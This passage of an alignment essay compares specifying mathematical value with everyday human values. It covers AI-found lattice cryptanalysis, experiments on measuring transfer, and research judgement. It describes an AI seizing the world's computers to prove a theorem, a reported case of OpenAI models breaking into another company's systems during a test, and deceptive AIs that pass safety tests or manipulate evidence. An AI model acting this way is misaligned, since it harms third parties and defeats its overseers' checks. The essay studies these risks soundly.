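People often notice everyday mistakes at once. Someone who asks a chatbot to decline an invitation politely can see that the draft is rude before sending it. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. Most chatbot answers involve small decisions and developers retrain often, so much ordinary use is close to Christiano's low-stakes setting. One commenter on Christiano's post now thinks existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes version of alignment. That is plausible for problems like rude drafts, but many everyday decisions have high stakes, so the low-stakes version excludes them by definition.

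A chatbot that recommends a pension with high fees may do harm that its user discovers only thirty years later. Other mistakes, such as revealing a secret, show immediately but are irreversible. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* gives the example of stolen biometric data, since people can change a stolen password but not their face or fingerprints.

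| Mistake | When it shows | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes a rude refusal | At once | Yes, by rewriting it |
| It recommends an expensive pension | Perhaps after decades | Only in part |
| It reveals a user's secret | Often at once | No |
| A mathematical AI proves a dull theorem | When an expert reads it | Yes, by ignoring it |
| It drops a valuable theory | Perhaps never | Yes, if somebody finds the theory again |
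| It publishes a practical attack on a cipher | When somebody uses it | No |

The last column matters because rare permanent losses can outweigh many ordinary mistakes. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 1% of them are mistakes, and each mistake takes up one day of a referee's time. The ten mistakes then use ten referee-days. If one mistake in a hundred is irreversible, we should also expect 0.1 permanent losses, with a little under a 10% chance of at least one. If a permanent loss is worse than losing 100 referee-days, the expected harm from permanent losses is greater than the ten referee-days.

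If retraining halves the error rate after every 1,000 outputs, the ordinary mistakes take up 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … referee-days, a total that stays below 20. The expected number of permanent losses stays below 0.2, but half of that risk comes from the first 1,000 outputs, before any retraining.

Mistakes that each take little time to handle can also take a lot of time in total if they show late. Suppose the AI produces 1,000 outputs a day, 10 of them mistaken. If the mistakes show after three days, it makes 30 before the first correction. If they show after thirty years, it makes about 110,000, which would occupy a single referee for more than four centuries at one working day each. In practice, referees would not read most of them, which would save time but delay correction further.

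Christiano also warns that things can go badly wrong even if no single decision matters much. If people can't understand what AI systems are doing, a society can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". Advice that flatters its users a little every day could cause this, and so could a mathematical literature that gradually drifts towards quasitowers, even if each paper is respectable. The drift in mathematics would do much less harm, but fewer people would be able to object to it.

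### Theorems with consequences outside mathematics

In 1940, Hardy took comfort that nobody had found a use for number theory in war. RSA, an encryption system from the 1970s that now protects much of the internet, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. An advance in number theory can therefore threaten bank accounts and military secrets, although such theorems are a small part of the subject.

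On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind a newer kind of encryption, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. This encryption relies on *lattices*, which MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes as grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers can hide a secret in a lattice so that finding it seems impractical even for a quantum computer. Two US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, use *structured* lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes them more efficient. The pattern comes from number systems closely related to those in which Lamé's proof failed.

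One of the papers gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured-lattice problems in *quasi-polynomial* time. This running time grows much more slowly with lattice size than an exponential one, but the algorithm can still be slower at the sizes people use. Suppose, for illustration, that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps for a lattice of size *n*, and a new one takes 2 to the power of (log₂ *n*)⁴. At *n* = 256, the old attack takes 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one takes 2⁴⁰⁹⁶. They take the same number of steps at *n* = 65,536, and the new attack is faster for larger lattices.

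The real attack is also slower than existing methods at practical sizes. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers whose assessment is reported in IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. Stronger versions use more blocks of size 256 instead of larger blocks, which avoids the growth that would favour the new algorithm. Anthropic's other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

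So the papers broke nothing in use. The cryptographer Bart Preneel still called the attack "a big theoretical result" in The Standard's *Anthropic says mathematical find raises questions about some forms of post-quantum encryption*, and an AI with a perfect sense of mathematical significance would score such a result highly. It would score a practical attack even higher if that attack used the same ideas more powerfully. Mathematicians' standards are internal to their subject, so a theorem loses no credit under them for the damage it might do to a bank. Specifying significance better would not solve this problem, and might make it worse by directing the AI towards stronger attacks.

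The right time to publish a result also depends on everyday human values such as honesty, fairness and avoiding harm. Anthropic showed the results to cryptographers on 16 November, two weeks before releasing them, and shared drafts with the US government. Rumours spread in the meantime. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, quoted in The Block, blamed Anthropic for an "uncontrolled fear cycle". In AFP's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*, Toby Murray of the University of Melbourne saw little reason to keep a result with no immediate implications secret for so long. If it had been a practical attack, secrecy would have given banks time to repair their systems.

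At least one other company seems to treat this part of mathematics as high-stakes. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly warned in an internal message that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*, staff are no longer allowed to ask the company's models cryptography questions or use them for their own open-ended research. OpenAI has not confirmed the report.

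A separate discovery may matter sooner. Smout's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that the technology chief of Britain's cybersecurity agency called a new finding "valid" and said it concerns algorithms now in use, but gave no details. British and US officials see no immediate and widespread threat. But ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* describes attackers who already record encrypted traffic, hoping to decrypt it later. A theorem proved in 2030 could expose messages sent in 2026, and retraining the AI that proved it would not make them private again. Replacing the encryption is also slow. MeriTalk reports that US agencies have until 2035 to convert their remaining systems.

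Cryptographers do prepare for such failures. Knodel (2026) notes in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a mathematical breakthrough does not necessarily break a cipher, and that the field expects its algorithms to become obsolete. Finding a weakness in time can also prevent harm. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no production system was using.

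A developer could keep an AI away from cryptography and treat the rest of mathematics as low-stakes. This would work for most theorems, but it is hard to draw the line between cryptography and the rest. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI disproved it, and IT-Administrator reports that others have since used the disproof to design somewhat faster non-quantum attacks on structured lattices. A filter that excluded only questions about ciphers would have allowed the AI to work on the conjecture.

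### A harmless goal in a powerful system

Proving a theorem can be a dangerous goal for an AI, even if the theorem has no applications. In an old thought experiment, people ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into computers, killing everyone. *riemann hypothesis catastrophe*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, tentatively traces the idea to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. According to *Instrumental convergence*, the machine in Minsky's version takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. A machine built to make as many paper clips as possible would have reason to do the same. JoshuaFox (2012), in *Computronium*, extends the argument to any goal that more computing power would help achieve.

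An AI could do harm without malice or any mistake about mathematics. Suppose it has a 90% chance of finding a proof on its own computers, and a 99% chance if it seizes everyone else's. If its objective rewards only a proof, it scores higher on average by seizing them, and a proof checker would accept the result. The developers could add a penalty for using too much computing power, but they would also have to protect hospitals' electricity, other people's property and everything else the AI might use. The objective would then have to include a large part of everyday human values.

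Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the problem didn't require a solar system of computers, but it doesn't test the thought experiment, which concerns an AI with an open-ended goal and enough power to ignore people. In the announcement, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes guiding the work to the right setting before Claude moved ahead near the end. Yudkowsky considers the proof a warning because he expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test, including improving AI. *Understanding AI* concedes that the ability may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

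There is already evidence that an AI given a narrow goal can cause harm outside its task. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models tasked with scoring well on a cybersecurity test broke into another company's systems.

The stakes in mathematics therefore depend on the AI system and what it can access, as well as on the subject. For most theorems, a prover comes close to Christiano's low-stakes setting if it runs on a fixed set of computers, has no connection to the outside world and sends its results to mathematicians for review. An agent with the same objective does not come close if it has internet access and a budget.

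## What a result in mathematics would show about human values

Suppose a developer teaches a theorem prover which theorems are worth proving. Someone will then want to use the same method to teach a chatbot about harm and fairness. How strongly the success in mathematics supports this plan depends on whether mathematical value is easier or harder to specify than everyday human values.

### Four cases

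If mathematical value is easier to specify than everyday human values, a method that succeeds in mathematics may still be too weak for everyday values, so success is only weak evidence that it will work for them. Failure is strong evidence that it won't, because a method that can't handle the easier target probably can't handle the harder one. If mathematical value is harder to specify, success is strong evidence that the method will work for everyday values, and failure is only weak evidence that it won't.

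Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. Call a method adequate if it would capture everyday values well enough to use, and suppose that before the experiment there is a 50% chance that it is. After a success in mathematics, the chance becomes

P(adequate | success) = P(success | adequate) / [P(success | adequate) + P(success | inadequate)].

Suppose mathematics is easier, so that adequate methods succeed there 95% of the time and inadequate ones 60%. A success raises the chance that the methods are adequate to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or 61%. A failure lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), or 11%. If mathematics is harder, the two success rates might be 40% and 5%, which gives the second row of the table.

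| Mathematics is | Adequate methods succeed | Inadequate methods succeed | Chance of adequacy after success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Harder | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

The success rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. With these rates, the more informative outcome is the less likely one. The experiment succeeds 77.5% of the time if mathematics is easier and fails 77.5% of the time if it is harder.

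Someone who has no idea which target is harder can average the two rows. A success in mathematics then raises the chance to 67.5%, and a failure lowers it to 32.5%. A success also raises the chance that mathematics was the easy case from 50% to 77.5%. The 67.5% figure already includes this effect, but people encouraged by a success in mathematics may overlook it.

The fact that one task is easier than another isn't enough for results on the first to carry over to the second. Adding up a column of figures is easier than comforting a grieving friend, but plenty of people who are bad at sums are good at comforting. A result in mathematics is informative about human values only to the extent that adequate methods succeed in mathematics more often than inadequate ones. If both succeed equally often, the chance that a method is adequate stays at 50% whatever the result. Gwern's 2022 reply that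 aligning a mathematical AI has very little in common with the alignment problem proper implies that the difference in success rates is small.

### Why one ranking may not exist

Mathematical value could be easier to specify than everyday values on some of the five tests (agreement, short rules, good examples, robustness and easy correction) and harder on others. Mathematics has a machine-readable library, and a dull theorem does little harm. Everyday values have far more qualified judges and far better records of what people reject. The calculation leaves out this possibility because it assumes that one target is harder overall.

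How much each test should count in a combined ranking depends on the method used to specify the values. A programmer who writes rules by hand gains a lot from a precise library and almost nothing from a million rated conversations, while a developer who trains a reward model benefits mostly from the conversations. Mathematical value could therefore be easier to specify than everyday values for the programmer but harder for the developer.

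When the tests disagree like this, a result in mathematics transfers to everyday values only for the test that the experiment varied. Suppose researchers train two scorers on theorems that mathematicians accepted, but also give the second a collection of real dead ends. If only the second learns to reject a barren theory, the dead ends must be the reason, since nothing else differed. A developer can reasonably infer that a scorer of everyday advice will also need examples of bad advice, because a program can't learn to weigh a quality that never varies in its data, whatever the subject.

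Suppose another team has a prover write 10,000 theorems, with mathematicians correcting it after every thousand, and the prover ends up with excellent taste. This wouldn't show that the same procedure would teach a chatbot to recommend pensions, because the experiment never varied how much harm a mistake does or how long it takes to show. The team could discard the prover's early theorems, but customers who followed the chatbot's early recommendations would have to live on the pensions they chose.

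### Values beyond anyone's understanding

In both examples, people can eventually judge the output. A very capable AI may produce things that nobody can judge, and then value extrapolation becomes unavoidable. Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that such an AI aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, where those wishes would agree. In the simplest case, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains the diamond he wants. The diamond is in box B, and he would ask for B if he knew. In harder cases, the extrapolation changes the person as well as what he knows.

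Mathematicians already have a problem of this kind. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 may contain ideas that mathematicians would treasure if they could follow its 17 million lines. To identify those ideas, an AI would have to predict what mathematicians would value after years of further study, or with much better memories, because it couldn't find out by asking them now.

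These two predictions can differ. A number theorist of 1637 who spent a few years learning Noether's theory of ideals would probably have come to admire it, and a patient teacher could have explained every step. But a mathematician who could hold a million-line argument in mind might stop caring about short proofs, which people value partly because they can hold them in mind. It isn't clear that human mathematicians would want an AI to serve that mathematician's taste. The same doubt arises in ethics. People who lived for ten thousand years might think a broken promise trivial, but that would be a poor reason for a chatbot to break promises to people with ordinary lifespans.

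The first kind of prediction can at least be tested on past data. Gangloff used Mathlib's version history to recover its curated lists as they stood at four past dates, and trained a model on them. The model ranked the theorems that curators added later, over periods of up to two and a half years, at a median of the 87th to 89th percentile. This is a modest success, because most of the added theorems were already standard results that mathematicians teach and survey, so the curators were mainly recording old judgements.

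One could run a similar test in ethics by training a model on moral opinions from before 1800 and testing whether it can predict those of 2000. But a perfect score would show only that the model can predict how opinion changes, and opinion can change for the worse. Mathematics partly avoids this problem, because anyone can check whether a definition that later mathematicians admired shortens proofs.

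Yudkowsky's proposal also needs some *convergence*, meaning that people who start with different values come to agree more as they learn and reflect. If Gowers's problem-solvers and theory-builders studied the 17 million lines for fifty years and came to value the same parts, that would be some evidence about ethics. It would show that reflection can remove a disagreement that had looked like a difference of temperament.

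A result in mathematics would not be strong evidence about human values. Disagreements about a theory's worth are often partly about facts that become clear with time, such as whether the theory will ever solve anything. But two people can agree on every fact about 2 trillion lives barely worth living and still disagree about whether such a world would be good. Some mathematicians would also leave the field during the fifty years, so those who stayed might agree only because the others had left.

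Convergence is therefore probably easier in mathematics, so lasting disagreement there would be more informative than agreement. But the disagreement could last simply because mathematicians can leave a difference of taste unresolved for centuries, while neighbours have to agree on a rule about noise. The neighbours' rule, however, may be a compromise that neither side thinks is right, which isn't the kind of agreement Yudkowsky was looking for.

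Gangloff notes that agreement within one culture may reflect only what people have learned to value together, and so calls a shared standard *more objective* the further it holds across communities. Weights fitted on Mathlib passed one such test on HOL Light, a library for a different proof checker. They predicted which HOL Light theorems are named after a person slightly better than weights fitted on HOL Light itself (AUROC 0.749 against 0.715). But the two communities learned much the same mathematics. A far better test, which nobody can run, would compare the two isolated groups that Barkeshli and colleagues imagined.

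Mathematicians have settled a deep dispute before. In 1901 Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself exactly when it isn't, so the informal set theory of the time was contradictory. Tao dates the resulting crisis from about 1900 to 1930, and notes that the foundations that came out of it have survived a century of strenuous testing. Tao expects the present turmoil over the goals of mathematics to leave the community stronger in the same way, once mathematicians make those goals explicit.

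Population ethics also has a contradiction among principles that most people find convincing. Philosophers have worked on it since Parfit's 1984 book, longer than the crisis in the foundations of mathematics lasted, without settling it. Mathematicians may have had an easier time because they could drop the assumption that every property defines a set and still keep nearly all the mathematics they used. Nobody has found a principle about population that people would give up as easily. Agreement about axioms is therefore a poor guide to whether people would agree about ethics.

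### Judging alignment research

Mathematical significance may resemble a third target, the quality of arguments in alignment research, more closely than it resembles everyday values. Many researchers hope that AI will do much of this research, and some of it consists of arguments about AI systems that don't exist yet. An AI that does this work has to judge which of those arguments are good.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they can use experiments or formal methods. In *conceptual research*, such as philosophy or forecasts of the distant future, they can only think and argue about the work. The category depends on which checks are available when people need to judge the work. Einstein's theory of relativity was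 a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in this sense, because people could test it with experiments and mathematics.

Carlsmith classes mathematics as normal science, since people are good at telling whether a proof is correct. Judging a result's significance fits his definition of conceptual research better. Lasker's contemporaries could not have used an experiment or a proof checker to find out how valuable his 1905 theorem would be. Later work in algebra showed its value, but Carlsmith counts forecasting as conceptual precisely because the answer arrives after the evaluator needs it.

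Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*. Proving a result is a *crisp* task, because experts can verify success. A *fuzzy* task has no clear criteria, but it may still be easy to supervise, as when people check whether a picture contains a bus. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise because human judgement of them is systematically flawed. Most everyday requests are closer to the easily supervised kind. The paper lists deciding which research directions are worth pursuing among the hard tasks, and an AI exploring mathematics has to do almost exactly that.

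Some evidence suggests that such decisions are hard in AI safety. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten safety researchers to score research proposals written by an AI system. When two researchers independently judged the same pair of proposals, they agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. Afterwards, researchers from different discussion pairs agreed on only 49% of all judgements, so discussion did not help in general. Agreement on judgements made with strong confidence rose from 59% to 68%, so discussion may have helped there, but the 68% is based on only 65 comparisons.

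From the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the researchers' disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique will generalise. They attribute another 21% to different weights on importance, novelty and tractability, and 17% to somebody misreading the proposal. Only the disagreements over weights are clearly about values. If disputes over the worth of mathematics have similar causes in similar proportions, better information would resolve many of them.

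Baig and colleagues built a test of 92 pairs of research proposals from the clearest judgements. They estimate that experts would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time. Language models did better at guessing which results mathematicians put in their introductions (67% to 70%), and much better at matching majority verdicts on everyday conduct (88% to 89%). On these figures, research judgement looks closer to mathematics than to everyday conduct. But the proposals all came from one AI system and may have been unusually alike. They also described experiments, which ought to be easier to judge than purely conceptual work.

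In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI ran a broader test, giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from graphic design to short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, judged the models by the standards Epoch expects of people, and the leading models averaged 65%. By November the best average was 82%, but Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, still found that none of six models met the standard for employees. On research tasks the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is alarming because developers might use such models as judges.

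AI systems had by then settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics, so great skill at clearly defined tasks had not brought equal skill at picking out what matters. The same gap separates proving theorems from choosing which ones to prove. However, Epoch's tasks included little or no conceptual alignment research, so the test supports the comparison only weakly.

On balance, mathematical significance seems to resemble research judgement more than everyday values do. In both, few people are qualified to judge, their verdicts come late, and researchers seldom publish their dead ends. Alignment is worse off in one respect because, as Carlsmith points out, it is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback.

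Judging mathematical significance and judging AI safety both depend on fallible human judgement, but mathematicians have more time to correct their mistakes. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and Bowkis and colleagues note that experiments and a better theory eventually put them right. Mathematicians can also wait for later work to correct their taste, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone finds the error. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* makes the related point that people working to make AI more capable can fall back on objective measures such as revenue and can try again after a failure, while alignment has only fallible human judgement.

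Safety assessments also require the skill of combining evidence that overlaps. Suppose a trustworthy AI passes a type of test 90% of the time, a deceptive one passes 30% of the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. If the AI passes three independent tests, the chance that it is trustworthy rises to 27/28, or 96%. If the tests share a flaw and always give the same result, three passes count as only one, and the chance is 75%. Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI researchers built from the same model will produce a lot of overlapping evidence. An AI could have superb mathematical taste and still treat such evidence as independent, so success with mathematics wouldn't test for this mistake.

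### An experiment to measure transfer

Researchers could replace the invented success rates with measured ones by testing many methods, since they can't estimate a rate from a single success or failure. They might test forty ways of teaching a value to an AI, using comparisons, written principles or debates between models, with different amounts of data. All forty should start from the same base model. Otherwise the more capable models would do better at everything, and the results would correlate because of differences between the models, not the methods.

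Each method would have to learn the worth of theorems, the acceptability of everyday conduct, and the quality of conceptual arguments. For the third, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues have already collected 951 critiques of positions on subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). Experts rated each critique on several scales, including how successfully it attacks a point and how central that point is to the position.

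Comparisons between mathematics and everyday values have so far been unfair because the items, judges and instructions all differed. In a fairer comparison, researchers would choose pairs of items on which two qualified judges agree equally often, perhaps 75% of the time, whichever kind of value is being tested. Judges would first rate the items alone and state their confidence, then discuss them and rate them again, as in the study by Baig and colleagues. Judges who had taken no part in those discussions would provide the answers for the test. The items should be newer than the base model's training data.

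A method would succeed on a target if it predicted the judges' choices on both familiar and unfamiliar items, such as new definitions or new kinds of dilemma, and if its scorer remained reliable under optimisation. An AI would test the scorer by generating many outputs, keeping the highest-scoring ones, and submitting them to a fresh panel. If three people each judged 50 pairs for every method, each target would need 6,000 judgements. At 15 minutes each, the mathematical judgements would take 1,500 hours of experts' time, which is expensive but possible.

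Suppose 20 of the 40 methods pass on everyday values. Of those, 16 also pass on mathematics, as do 6 of the other 20. A method that passes on mathematics has a 73% chance (16/22) of passing on everyday values, and one that fails on mathematics has a 22% chance (4/18). These rates would be rough with so few methods. The 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 20 runs from about 58% to 92%.

In a second stage, researchers would look for the cause of any difference by imposing the limitations of mathematical data on the everyday data, one at a time. They could delete the rejected options from the training data, cut the judges to a handful, or hold back most verdicts until the end. Suppose a method predicts 75% of choices about everyday conduct and 64% of choices about theorems, and deleting the rejected options lowers the first figure to 65%. The lack of recorded failures would then explain nearly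 all of the gap, and mathematicians could narrow it by writing up their failed attempts. If none of the limitations made much difference, the claim that mathematical value is the harder target would look stronger, because the difficulty would seem to lie in mathematical value itself.

Neither stage covers values that nobody can yet judge. Carlsmith suggests approaching those in steps. If people can evaluate problems at levels one and two but not at level three, they can train an AI on level one and test it on level two, as evidence of how it would do on level three. For mathematics, the levels might be undergraduate theorems, current research, and theories that no human has understood. For everyday values, they might be quarrels between flatmates, decisions in a hospital, and choices about the long future. The most useful finding would be that methods that generalize from level one to level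 two in mathematics also do so in ethics. People would still have to trust the AI at level three, and Carlsmith warns that the approach fails with an AI that deliberately manipulates the evidence. Such an AI could do well at the first two levels because people can check its work there.
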